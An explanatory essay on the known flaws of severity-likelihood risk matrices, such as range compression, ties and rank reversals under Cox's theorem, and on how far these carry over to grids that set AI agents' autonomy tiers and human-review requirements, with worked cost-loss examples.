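# Flaws of severity-likelihood risk matrices and whether they carry over to AI agent autonomy tiers

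## How risk matrices work and how they came to be used for AI agents

A risk matrix is a table for sorting hazards. One side grades likelihood, the other grades severity, and each cell assigns a priority, usually shown as a colour. Engineers, regulators and managers use these tables to decide which hazards to deal with first. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found them in fields such as terrorism analysis, highway construction, office buildings and climate policy, and set off a long run of criticism. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 separate problems.

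Companies and governments now use similar tables and scores to decide how much an AI agent, a program that takes actions on someone's behalf, may do before a person has to approve. Whether the criticisms of risk matrices apply to these newer tables depends partly on how a matrix works and partly on how people use the result.

### The axes, the cells and the colours

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, contains a complete and much-copied risk matrix. It defines risk as a combination of the severity of a mishap and the probability that it will occur. Severity is the size of the possible consequences, in deaths, injuries, environmental damage or money, and is divided into four categories. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost $10 million or more, Critical from $1 million, Marginal from $100,000, and Negligible below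 that.

Likelihood, which the Department calls probability, runs from Frequent ("likely to occur often in the life of an item") down to Improbable, which generally means less than one in a million. A further level, Eliminated, covers hazards that designers have removed altogether. Every remaining pair of ratings gets one of four risk levels:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
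|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

So a fault that could kill a crew member, and that analysts consider unlikely but possible during the aircraft's life, is rated Catastrophic and Remote, which makes its risk level Serious. The Department prefers to base the probability rating on real frequency data. Where none exist, analysts use the verbal descriptions.

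Oil companies fill in their matrices in much the same way. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of a paper by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel, describes five steps. First, the company chooses the size of the grid and the number of colours. Five by five is the most common size, though some firms use three by three and others eight by eight. Second, it lists the events that could go wrong, such as drilling a particular section of a hole. Third, it estimates a range of losses and a probability for each bad outcome, for instance a loss of 1 to 5 million dollars with a 40% chance. Fourth, it places each outcome in a cell, and fifth, it ranks the outcomes by score. Risks in green cells are acceptable, those in yellow cells should be monitored and reduced where possible, and those in red cells must be mitigated. People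 from the operating company, its contractors and its partners usually do most of this together in one meeting.

The grades on each axis form an ordinal scale, which gives only an order. Krisper compares it to finishing places in a sports event, which show that the winner beat the runner-up but not by how much. Differences and ratios between places mean nothing. In contrast, one probability, distance or sum of money can be twice as large as another, so it makes sense to multiply these quantities.

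Multiplying the probability of a harm by its size gives the expected loss, which in the drilling example is between 400,000 and 2 million dollars. Thomas and his co-authors take this product to be what "risk" means when people use a matrix, and most critics judge matrices against it. On this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million dollars is exactly as bad as a certain loss of a thousand, and many sensible people would disagree.

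### How the matrix spread

*MIL-STD-882A* (1977), an early edition of the military standard, already has separate headings for hazard severity and hazard probability under risk assessment. The current text, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), amends the 2012 edition. In aviation, the USAF Airworthiness Office's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* applies the method to programmes that design, buy, operate or modify military aircraft. According to the publisher Wolters Kluwer, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority also prints an example matrix in its guidance on safety management. In oil and gas, the American Petroleum Institute, the Norwegian standards body NORSOK and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) all recommend matrices. Cox attributes much of the spread of matrices to standards like these, because a firm that follows the standard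 also adopts its matrix.

Standards extended the same approach to AI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of general risk standards that includes a 2023 standard for AI systems, ISO/IEC 23894. It notes that experts wrote the AI standards largely before general-purpose models arrived, with narrow systems in mind.

The step most relevant to AI agents came in Singapore, whose first AI governance framework recommended setting the level of human involvement with a matrix of severity and probability, according to Forrester's *Singapore’s Model AI Governance Framework Sets Out To Help Organizations Deploy AI*. The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), from the country's data protection regulator, also allowed organisations to weigh other factors, such as whether a harm is reversible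 and whether human involvement is practical. Computer Weekly reported that DBS Bank applied the matrix to a model that looks for money laundering and chose to let the model decide about transactions while a person supervises. Unlike an agent, that model only made judgements and did not act on them.

### AI agents and their five levels of autonomy

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines one broadly as a software system that contains one or more AI models, operates in an environment and takes actions there. It acts through tools, which are other programs it can call to search the web, run code, change a database or make a payment.

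They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent's designers mean it to operate without the user's involvement. This makes autonomy separate from capability and from the range of things an agent can do. A program that can only use a calculator but runs all day unattended has high autonomy, while a powerful agent with dozens of tools that asks before every step has low autonomy. Developers can therefore set an agent's autonomy, which makes a table for setting it possible.

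Feng and colleagues name each of their five levels after the role the user plays and illustrate them all with one example, a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

- **Level 1, operator.** The user plans and drives the work. The agent offers help, for example by suggesting search terms when the user opens a browser, and carries out no suggestion until the user accepts it.
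- **Level 2, collaborator.** User and agent draw up a plan and divide the work. The agent might summarise reports while the user analyses the data, and the user can take over the agent's part at any moment.
- **Level 3, consultant.** The agent plans and does the work, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences along the way, such as which literature to read more deeply. The user can pause it and request changes but may have no means of taking over.
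- **Level 4, approver.** The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature on a consequential action.
- **Level 5, observer.** The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other influence.

They think level 1 suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 suits tasks with many low-stakes decisions, but they don't give a procedure for choosing a level. An agent grid provides one. The term covers any table or score that uses ratings of stakes, likelihood or similar factors to decide how much independence an agent gets. The result is an autonomy tier, which can range from requiring approval for every action to requiring none.

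### Three forms of agent grid

Some grids keep the two axes of the old matrix. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published version 1.5 of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in May 2026. The framework treats risk as a function of likelihood and impact and lists factors that raise each. Impact is greater when the agent has more access to sensitive data and external systems, when its actions are broader in scope or harder to undo, and when the field tolerates less error. An email to an outsider, for example, cannot be undone the way a meeting booking can. Likelihood rises with the complexity of the task and the system, exposure to untrusted outside content, reliance on a vendor's agent whose workings the organisation cannot see, and the agent's level of autonomy.

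IMDA provides no matrix cells or cut-offs, so each organisation has to decide for itself how much complexity is too much. It does describe four degrees of human involvement to choose from, adapted from Feng and colleagues. These range from a person approving every action, through a person approving only critical steps such as deleting a database, to a person checking afterwards, if at all. IMDA explains that an organisation would want a range of settings because continuous human oversight of every agent workflow "becomes impractical at scale", and people who must approve too much stop paying attention.

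Other grids sort kinds of action directly into tiers by severity and reversibility. Dayos, an automation company whose scheme IMDA reproduces, lets its agent handle low-severity, reversible IT requests by itself, requires an engineer's approval for the middle tier, and bars the agent from the top tier.

The remaining grids combine ratings into a score. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Calibrating AI Controls to Real Risk* (2025) introduces CBRA, which multiplies ratings of criticality, autonomy, permissions and impact. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, rate an agent on twelve dimensions and combine the results into three tiers. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores impact from 1 to 10 and autonomy from 1 to 5. These scores affect an agent's independence less directly than the Dayos tiers do, because autonomy is one of the inputs and the result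 mostly determines how many safeguards the agent needs. In ARC, however, the top tier can require a company's board to approve the agent before deployment.

### Ranking hazards and authorising actions

The older matrices and the agent grids look alike, but people use them to answer different questions. Wilkinson and David (2009), in *Back to Basics*, describe the traditional use of a matrix, which is to compare risks with one another, for example within a single system, so that managers can rank them and allocate money and effort. They wrote that using a matrix to decide whether a single risk is tolerable, as some industries did, "stretches the Risk Matrix concept beyond its breaking point".

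An agent grid permits or refuses one kind of action at a time, which is the use Wilkinson and David warned against. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives about the simplest version of such a rule, which can be applied without comparing one action with another. It advises that automated policy can handle low-risk, reversible actions, while actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence still need human review.

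Classic risk matrices are also used to authorise risks, so they differ from agent grids only in part. In the oil industry, red means "unacceptable". The Department of Defense requires an official to formally accept each known risk before anyone exposes people or equipment to it, and a representative of the system's users must concur if the level is Serious or High. The level affects who must agree, but someone always must, whereas in the lowest tier of an agent grid the agent acts without anyone checking first. The military official also accepts a hazard for a given configuration or event, while an agent's tier may determine how thousands of separate actions a week are handled.

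Errors of order within a tier matter less for an agent grid than for a classic risk matrix, while errors about which tier a case belongs in matter more. Suppose a safety manager has five hazards and the money to fix two. If the matrix swaps the second and third, the manager fixes the wrong one, and since budgets vary, a mistake anywhere in the order might matter. If an agent grid swaps two kinds of action that both belong in the "approve every time" tier, nothing changes, because both go to a reviewer anyway. But if the grid puts one of them in the "no approval" tier, the agent will carry out that action unsupervised every time it comes up.

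Ranking within a tier matters only when reviewers have more requests than they can handle, because they may then work through the queue in order of score. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a maximum review load per person and per tier, which would prevent this overload.

### When a human review pays for itself

To call a case wrongly tiered, one needs some independent idea of the right tier. A simple calculation supplies one. Let *p* be the probability that an action is wrong, *L* the loss if a wrong action goes through, *d* the share of errors that a reviewer catches, and *c* the cost of one review. Without review, the expected loss per action is *p* × *L*. With review, the organisation pays *c* every time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the total is *c* + (1 − *d*) × *p* × *L*. Review is the cheaper option when

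*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

In words, a human review pays when the loss it can be expected to prevent is larger than its cost.

Suppose an agent pays suppliers' invoices and gets one payment in 200 wrong, and a wrong payment costs 2,000 dollars on average. Without review, the average loss is 10 dollars per payment. A clerk who catches 80% of the errors prevents 8 dollars of that loss, and each check costs 5 dollars of the clerk's time, so the review is worth doing. If the clerk gets bored and catches only 40%, the review prevents 4 dollars of loss and is no longer worth doing, even though the agent and the stakes haven't changed.

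Versions of this rule appear in recent work on automation. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives it for software that reads figures off financial documents, and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits fields with different stakes. If the reviewer catches every fault, the rule reduces to the standard cost-loss model, in which review is worthwhile when the probability of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) calculates that, with a 30% chance of a fault, review is worthwhile if it costs 20% of the loss but not if it costs 40%.

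Losses can also be measured in time rather than money. In an experiment with AI reviewers, *Counting the Bandages* (2026) counted a full check as 27 minutes and an escaped error as ten hours, so checking breaks even at an error rate of 27/600, or 4.5%. Over 540 sessions, the reviewers nearly always checked everything or nothing, and they switched between the two close to that rate. They had the error rate and both time figures, while most people who place an agent in a tier don't have all of this information.

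The cost-loss model also gives the cost of a tiering mistake. An unnecessary review wastes only the cost of the review, while a missing one can cost the whole loss minus the review cost saved. When a review costs a fifth of the loss, letting one fault through is four times as expensive as one unnecessary review. For a 2,000-dollar payment and a 5-dollar review, the ratio is 399 to 1.

Two of the four quantities are less stable than the formula suggests. The cost of a review includes the delay to everything else waiting for the same person. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows that as the queue grows, a draft must be more likely to contain an error before checking it is worthwhile, so more drafts go out unread. The loss can also grow, because an unreviewed error may affect later actions that nobody reviews either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by making the harm per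 action rise with the share of actions left unreviewed. For an agent whose harm per action is a third of the cost of a review, the simple rule is to review nothing, but if errors spread at the rate the model assumes, the policy with the lowest total cost is to review about a fifth of the actions.

The rule also doesn't account for aversion to catastrophe. Suppose one of the invoice agent's possible actions has a one-in-a-million chance of losing the firm 5 million dollars, and the same clerk, who again would prevent 80% of such losses, could check it for 5 dollars. The check prevents 4 dollars of expected loss, so by the rule it isn't worth doing. If losing 5 million dollars would close the firm, its owners would be right to pay for the check anyway. A grid that sends this action to a human departs from the rule, but that alone isn't evidence that the grid is flawed.

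## Very different risks in the same category

An organisation needs to know the expected loss of each action to decide whether human review is worthwhile, but a risk matrix gives it only a category that covers a range of risks. Range compression is the loss of information when risks of very different sizes fall into the same category or cell. Two risks with the same rating but different expected losses form a tie.

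### The spread inside a cell

In a cell that covers likelihoods of 1% to 10% and losses of $10,000 to $100,000, expected losses can differ by a factor of 100. The smallest is 1% of $10,000, or $100, and the largest is 10% of $100,000, or $10,000. This factor is the ratio of the top to the bottom of the likelihood band multiplied by the same ratio for the loss band, which here is 10 times 10.

Narrower bands reduce the spread. JPT's summary of the oil-industry paper mentions a probability band of 10% to 20% and a loss band of $5 million to $20 million. Together, these give expected losses that range from $500,000 to $4 million, a factor of 8. The spread has no limit if the lowest band starts at zero or the highest band has no ceiling.

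A rating also discards the precision of the assessor's estimate. Krisper points out that the category's range replaces the assessor's own, so a narrow estimate becomes wider and an estimate that straddles a boundary loses one end. Suppose an assessor with good data puts the chance of an error at 2% to 3% and the loss at $20,000 to $30,000, which gives an expected loss of $400 to $900. Anyone who reads the grid knows only that the expected loss is between $100 and $10,000.

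A colour or tier covers an even wider range of risks than a single cell, since it usually includes several cells. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) built a matrix for infections that patients can catch from donated blood, using Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996. Each frequency band spanned a factor of ten, and the severity scores rose in steps of ten from 10 to 100,000. The green, low-risk category included both bacterial contamination, with a frequency of 26 in a million and a severity of 100, and the TT virus, which 30% of donors carried and which had a severity of 10. Multiplying frequency by severity gives about 0.003 for the bacteria and 3 for the virus, so two risks about a thousandfold apart shared one colour. The severity scores are judgements, but most of the gap comes from the frequencies, and a tenfold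 higher severity for the bacteria would still leave the two risks about a hundredfold apart.

### How many pairs a matrix can put in order

Cox calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. That result depends on the distribution from which the hazards are drawn. In Cox's simplest example, a grid with two bands on each axis, probability and impact are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, according to Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009).

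Under these assumptions, a quarter of all hazards land in each of the four cells. One cell is High, one is Low and the other two are Medium. The pairs then divide as follows:

- In 12.5% of pairs, one hazard is High and the other is Low. The High one always has the larger expected loss, so the matrix is certain to order them correctly.
- In 37.5% of pairs, both hazards have the same rating. Choosing the larger one is a coin flip.
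- In the remaining 50%, one hazard is Medium and the other isn't. The matrix is more often right than wrong, but it can be wrong.

The same calculation for larger grids gives quite different results depending on the design. With the three-colour colourings that Krisper reprints, which satisfy Cox's consistency rules, the share of pairs guaranteed to be ordered correctly is about 12% for a three-by-three grid, 22% for four by four and 16% for five by five. Adding cells doesn't steadily raise the share, because there are still only three colours.

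The "less than 10%" figure is an example that depends on how hazards are distributed over the grid, and real hazards don't spread evenly. If nearly all of them fall in one cell, nearly all pairs tie. If half are in the High corner and half in the Low corner, the matrix is certain to order half of all pairs correctly, and the other half tie. The figure also isn't an error rate, because a matrix will order many of the uncertain pairs correctly.

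Cox's figure also measures how well a matrix ranks risks. For an agent grid, ranking matters less than putting each case in the right tier, which a grid could do even if it gave many cases the same rating.

### Half a million profiles and three tiers

Range compression doesn't require a likelihood axis. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) extends Cox's criticism from matrices to scoring methods, and Liu and colleagues' ARC scheme for agents shows how severe the compression can be. ARC rates twelve properties of an agent from 1 to 3, including how sensitive its data is, how many people a failure could affect and whether its actions can be reversed. It uses a veto rule, so a single 3 puts the agent in the top tier, High risk, whatever its other ratings are.

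Twelve ratings with three values each allow 3¹², or 531,441, different profiles. Under the rules for the twelve dimensions alone, they divide like this:

| Tier | Condition | Profiles | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | every rating is 1 | 1 | 0.0002% |
| Medium | at least one 2, no 3 | 4,095 | 0.8% |
| High | at least one 3 | 527,345 | 99.2% |

The Medium count is 2¹² minus the profile with only 1s, and everything else is High. ARC also rates any agent at the highest autonomy level as High risk, which could only move more cases into High.

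These shares don't predict how many real agents will be High risk, because real agents don't spread evenly over the profiles. An agent's ratings tend to go together. For example, an assistant that only looks things up will usually score 1 for its authority to act, its reach into other systems and the reversibility of what it does. When Liu and colleagues scored typical examples of seven kinds of agent, four came out High, three Medium and none Low. The High share was therefore 57%, which is still large but well below 99%.

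The four High examples include two very different systems. One is a decision-support tool that gives recommendations to someone like a doctor or a banker. A human makes the final decision, and the tool's only 3 is for the sensitivity of the data it reads. The other is a physical agent, such as a surgical robot or a driverless car. It runs at the highest autonomy level and has 3s for autonomy, authority to act, the scale of possible harm and irreversibility. ARC recommends the same class of controls for both, such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators. Since ARC doesn't require estimates of probability or loss, we can't calculate how much the two systems' expected losses differ, but they are unlikely to be equal.

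Liu and colleagues chose this design deliberately because they hold that no number of low-risk properties should offset one high-risk property. They note that an average would have hidden the decision-support tool's access to regulated data. They concede that the rule could be too restrictive, citing ambient voice technology, which Britain's National Health Service introduced despite its high-risk features and which they credit with large gains in efficiency. They reply that a warning lets developers add safeguards early in the product's life. That is a good reason to flag such a system, but it doesn't show that the system needs the same controls as a surgical robot.

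### When a tie does damage

The tie in ARC doesn't matter if both systems deserve outside validation, even though one is far more dangerous, because a tier only has to determine how a system is treated. We can use the rule for when a review is worthwhile to test whether both deserve it.

A review is worthwhile when the expected loss exceeds the break-even point, which is the cost of the review divided by the share of errors the reviewer catches. Putting different risks in the same cell does harm when the break-even point falls within that cell's range of expected losses, because some cases in the cell are then worth reviewing and others aren't, but the grid treats them all alike.

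Take the cell with expected losses from $100 to $10,000. Suppose a review costs $100 and the reviewer catches half of all errors, so that the break-even point is $200. Four actions from this cell compare as follows:

| Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Loss a review prevents | Net gain from a $100 review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $100 | $50 | −$50 |
| 2% | $10,000 | $200 | $100 | $0 |
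| 5% | $40,000 | $2,000 | $1,000 | $900 |
| 10% | $100,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $4,900 |

The break-even point lies inside the cell, so no single treatment is right for every action in it. Reviewing every action wastes at most $50 per action, while reviewing none loses up to $4,900 per action, so an organisation that has to choose one treatment for this cell should choose review.

The damage from the tie then depends on where the cases lie. Suppose they spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so that error rates between 1% and 2% are as common as those between 5% and 10%, and the losses follow the same pattern. Only about 5% of cases then fall below $200, so the tie does damage by the strict test, but only a little. The damage would be much larger if the break-even point were $1,000, near the middle of the cell, with half the cases on each side.

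If a review cost $40, the break-even point would be $80 and every case in the cell would be worth reviewing. If it cost $6,000, the break-even point would be $12,000 and none would. In both situations the hundredfold spread inside the cell is harmless. But the assessor who had narrowed the expected loss to between $400 and $900 knew enough to show that a $100 review pays, and that information was lost when the estimate was converted to a rating.

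Repeating an action doesn't change the break-even point, since the costs and benefits both apply to each action, but it multiplies the damage. An agent that takes the $100 action 1,000 times a week, with a review each time, wastes $50,000 a week. A risk matrix has no good way to show this. Vatanpour and colleagues quote an international standard that lists, as one limitation of risk matrices, that no particular number of low risks counts as a medium risk.

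The same test works for a whole tier. For ARC's High-risk tier, an organisation would have to estimate the expected losses of its least and most dangerous agents, then check whether the cost of outside validation is justified for both. The scheme doesn't supply these figures. The count of profiles shows only that the tier is very broad, and a broader tier is more likely to contain a break-even point.

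### What finer and logarithmic bands recover

An obvious remedy is to use more bands. Splitting both bands of the example cell at their logarithmic midpoints, about 3.2% and $32,000, turns the one cell into four. Expected losses run from $100 to $1,000 in the lowest cell, from about $316 to $3,160 in the two mixed cells, and from $1,000 to $10,000 in the highest. Only the lowest cell now contains the $200 break-even point, so the treatment of the other three is settled.

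Splitting the cells further shrinks the undecided area but never removes it. The likelihood and loss pairs with an expected loss of $200 form a downward-sloping line, while the cells have horizontal and vertical sides, so the line always cuts through some of them. The extra bands help only near that line. Splitting the highest cell again would make the grid look more precise without changing how any action is treated.

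Where the bands fall matters as much as how many there are. Krisper compares two ways of dividing a range from 0 to 100 into five levels. With equal steps, 0.01 and 20 share the lowest level although 20 is 2,000 times larger, while the top level, from 80 to 100, spans a factor of only 1.25. With logarithmic steps, the boundaries are 0.01, 0.1, 1 and 10, and every level above the lowest spans a factor of ten. Equal steps therefore separate risks least well at the low end, where a good agent's error rates should be. Levine (2012), in *Improving risk matrices*, recommends logarithmic axes because they better separate hazards whose sizes differ widely.

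Logarithmic bands don't remove the spread. A cell that covers a tenfold range of severity and a tenfold range of likelihood can still contain risks that differ by a factor of 100. Vatanpour and colleagues found a category spanning a thousandfold range of risk in a matrix that used logarithmic bands.

Finer bands also need better data. *A review of qualitative risk assessment in animal health* notes that more categories raise the resolution of an assessment but can lower its accuracy, or the assessors' confidence in it, when the data are limited. Suppose an agent makes one error in 100 trial runs. That result is only about two and a half times as probable if its true error rate is 1% as if it is 3%. An assessor with no other evidence can't reliably tell whether the rate is above or below 2%, so splitting a category at 2% would mean guessing which side the agent belongs on.

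Logarithmic scales are also harder to read. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* cites a survey of American professional ecologists in which 56% correctly interpreted graphs with two logarithmic axes, compared with 93% for graphs with ordinary axes. A manager who assumes the levels are evenly spaced will underestimate the difference between neighbouring levels, even when the ratings are correct.

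### Ties and a limited number of reviewers

When there are too few reviewers, ties become a problem even in a tier where every case deserves a review, because reviewers can't use the grid to choose among the tied cases.

Suppose an agent sends 100 requests a day to a tier and the reviewers have time to check 20. Ten of the requests have an expected loss of $10,000 each and the other 90 have one of $100 each, so all of them could come from the example cell. The reviewers again catch half of the errors in the requests they check. If they pick requests at random, they will check an average of two high-loss requests and 18 low-loss ones, and prevent $10,900 of expected loss. If they knew which requests were high-loss, they would check all ten of those and ten of the others, and prevent $50,500. Ranking all 100 requests equally therefore costs the organisation an expected $39,600 a day.

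Cox concluded that the categories of a risk matrix can't support effective allocation of resources, and reviewers' time is one such resource. The problem is likely to be greatest in the top tier, where, as Krisper notes, the highest risks clump together although they may be orders of magnitude apart. If a company has four agents in ARC's High tier and can validate only two this year, the tier doesn't help it choose which two. The company could go back to the twelve ratings, which are still on file, but ARC has no rule for ordering agents within the tier.

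A broad tier can also make its reviewers less effective. If the number of requests rises and the reviewers' attention slips, so that they catch a quarter of errors instead of half, the expected loss at which a $100 review breaks even rises from $200 to $400. If cases are spread evenly across the cell on a logarithmic scale, the share not worth reviewing rises from about 5% to 18%. If reviewers catch only a tenth of errors, the break-even point is $1,000, and half of the reviews cost more than the losses they prevent.

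## Smaller risks rated above larger ones

A rank reversal occurs when a risk matrix gives the smaller of two risks the higher rating, rather than rating them the same, as in a tie. In a grid that sets an AI agent's autonomy, this can mean that an action with a small expected loss waits for a person's approval while one with a larger expected loss goes ahead unchecked.

### Two fuel leaks

Krisper retells Cox's example of two fuel leaks, one that spills an ounce five times an hour and another that spills ten pounds once a week. The example uses a matrix from the Department of Defense's *System Safety Program Requirements* (1993), an older edition of the military standard with three risk levels instead of four. Both leaks happen often enough to count as Frequent. An ounce is arguably a Negligible mishap, which makes the first leak a Medium risk. Ten pounds is Marginal or even Critical, and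 either category makes the second leak a High risk.

Over a week, the first leak releases 5 × 24 × 7 = 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, and the second releases 10 pounds. So the first leak gets the lower rating even though it releases more than five times as much fuel.

The small spill happens 840 times as often as the large one but is 1/160 the size. Both fall in the Frequent category, which has no upper limit, so only the difference in size affects their ratings.

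In the 1993 standard, the rating also determines who may accept a hazard that is not fully fixed. A High risk goes to the executive in charge of buying equipment for the whole service, a Medium risk to a programme executive below them, and a Low risk to the programme's own manager. The most senior of the three would therefore decide about the smaller leak.

This is an error only if the total amount of fuel is the right measure of harm. Ten pounds in one puddle might catch fire, while scattered ounces might evaporate. The matrix has the order right if a pound spilled all at once does more than 5.25 times as much harm as a pound spilled in ounces. More generally, Wall (2011) argues in *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* that a risk depends on how much the decision maker wants to avoid each outcome, as well as on the outcomes and their likelihoods.

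### Why cell borders cause reversals

An equal-risk curve joins all likelihood and severity pairs that have the same expected loss. If both axes run from 0 to 1, a likelihood of 1 with a severity of 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.3, and so does a likelihood of 0.5 with a severity of 0.6. The curve through these pairs is a hyperbola that falls from the upper left of the grid to the lower right.

Like the $200 break-even line in the earlier example, these curves cut across the cells' horizontal and vertical borders. A two-by-two grid split at 0.5 on each axis might label a risk High if both likelihood and severity are high, Low if both are low and Medium otherwise. A risk with a likelihood of 0.95 and a severity of 0.45 would then be Medium, with an expected loss of 0.43, while a risk with a likelihood and severity of 0.55 each would be High, with an expected loss of 0.30.

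Changing the measure of risk doesn't remove these reversals. Any measure that rises with both likelihood and severity has equal-risk curves that slope downwards, because a less likely harm has to be more severe to count as equally bad. Replacing expected loss with a measure that reflects the decision maker's preferences, as Wall recommends, would only change where the reversals occur. Logarithmic axes turn the hyperbolas of equal expected loss into straight lines, but these also slope downwards.

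### Cox's three conditions

Since no grid can avoid reversals altogether, Cox asked what a grid could still guarantee. Yellow here covers every category between green and red. Eight to Late states the three conditions as follows:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a line that slopes upwards from a green cell to a red cell must pass through at least one cell of another colour. A small increase in likelihood and severity then can't move a risk straight from the lowest category to the highest.
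- Consistent colouring: ideally, equal risks would get equal ratings. Since this is impossible, Cox requires it only at the extremes. A cell is red if its risks are at least as high as those in other red cells and none is as small as a risk in a green cell. The rule for green is the mirror image. A cell is yellow only if it lies between a red and a green cell, or if some of its risks are larger than some red ones and others are smaller than some green ones.

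Two lemmas follow from weak consistency. The first is that a red cell can't share an edge with a green cell. Suppose a green cell lies directly to the left of a red one, they meet at a severity of 0.5, and both cover likelihoods from 0.4 to 0.6. A risk just inside the green cell, near the top of the border, has an expected loss of about 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A risk just inside the red cell, near the bottom of the border, has an expected loss of about 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. The green risk is larger, which violates weak consistency. The same argument works for any shared edge, horizontal or vertical.

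The second lemma is that if the lower-left cell is green, no cell in the bottom row or the left column can be red. The green corner cell contains a risk with an expected loss above zero, say 0.01. Every cell in the bottom row includes likelihoods as close to zero as we like, so each also contains a risk smaller than 0.01. If one of these cells were red, a red risk would be smaller than a green one. The same argument applies to the left column, with severity in place of likelihood.

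A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours, because a matrix with only red and green cells would have a red cell next to a green one somewhere. A two-by-two grid can't satisfy betweenness, because a diagonal line can pass directly from its lower-left cell to its upper-right cell through the point where all four cells meet.

### The colouring that the theorem allows

Cox proved that in a matrix that satisfies all three conditions, the left column and bottom row are entirely green, and the second column and second row contain no red cells. The corner cell is green to begin with. The other cells in the left column and bottom row can't be red, and Eight to Late's sketch of the proof uses betweenness to rule out yellow. A red cell in the second column or second row would then share an edge with a green cell, which weak consistency forbids.

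For a three-colour grid of three by three or four by four, only one colouring is left. In the three-by-three grid, the left column and bottom row are green, the top-right cell is red and the other three cells are yellow. The four-by-four grid looks like this:

| Likelihood | Severity 1 (lowest) | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (highest) | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
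| 3 | Green | Yellow | Red | Red |
| 2 | Green | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| 1 | Green | Green | Green | Green |

In both grids, the lower of the two ratings determines the colour. In the four-by-four grid, a case is green if its lower rating is 1, yellow if it is 2 and red if it is 3 or 4. This is the opposite of a veto rule, in which the higher rating decides. Using the lower rating makes every improbable catastrophe green, which few safety managers would accept.

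The theorem guarantees only that red risks are larger than green ones, so the allowed colouring can still rate a smaller risk above a larger one when one of them is yellow. With equal bands in the three-by-three grid, a green risk can have an expected loss of almost 1/3, while a yellow one can have as little as 1/9. The lower-rated risk can therefore be almost three times as large. In the four-by-four grid, it can be almost four times as large.

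The rule that red and green cells can't share an edge applies to any grid. The ban on red in the bottom row and left column, and the theorem that builds on it, apply only if the lowest bands reach down to zero. Suppose the likelihood bands start at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, and the loss bands at $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000, with each band ending where the next begins. Expected losses then run from $1 to $100 in the lower-left cell and from $100 to $10,000 in the lower-right cell. The first cell can be green and the second red without rating a smaller risk above a larger one. But many real grids do have lowest bands that reach down to zero. The Department of Defense's 1993 example of numerical bands defines Improbable as anything below one in a million.

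The theorem also assumes that the axes have upper limits, but the Frequent category has none. The cell for Frequent and Negligible hazards covers every expected loss from almost nothing upwards, so neither red nor green would be consistent. Medium was therefore the best rating available for the ounce leak, and the reversal happened because frequency had no upper limit.

Matrices used in practice often fail tests less strict than Cox's. The oil-industry paper summarised in JPT found that most of the papers it examined contained inconsistently coloured matrices, and that some red cells were less risky than some yellow ones.

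### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox warns in his abstract that matrices can be "worse than useless" when severe risks tend to be rare and frequent risks tend to be mild. Vatanpour and colleagues describe the example behind the warning, in which likelihood equals a constant minus severity.

If every risk on the same two-by-two grid split at 0.5 has a likelihood of 0.75 minus its severity, no risk is High, because likelihood and severity can't both exceed 0.5. A risk is Low if its severity lies between 0.25 and 0.5, and its expected loss is then at least 0.125. All other risks are Medium and have expected losses below 0.125, so every Medium risk is smaller than every Low one.

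If the risks are evenly spread along this line, a third are Low and two thirds are Medium. In 44% of pairs the ratings differ, and the matrix gets the order wrong every time. In the other 56% the ratings tie, and breaking the ties by coin flip gets half of them right. The matrix therefore orders 28% of pairs correctly, while flipping a coin for every pair would order 50% correctly.

For an AI agent, let the likelihood axis run from 0 to 10% and the loss axis from 0 to $10,000. The boundaries are then 5% and $5,000, and the expected loss that separates Low from Medium actions is $125. Suppose a review costs $100 and the reviewer catches 80% of errors, so that the review also breaks even at $125. If Low actions go ahead alone and Medium actions go to a reviewer, the grid gets every action wrong:

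| Chance of error | Loss if wrong | Expected loss | Rating | Treatment | Net gain from a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% | $1,000 | $65 | Medium | Review | −$48 |
| 5.5% | $2,000 | $110 | Medium | Review | −$12 |
| 4.5% | $3,000 | $135 | Low | No review | $8 |
| 3.75% | $3,750 | $141 | Low | No review | $12.50 |
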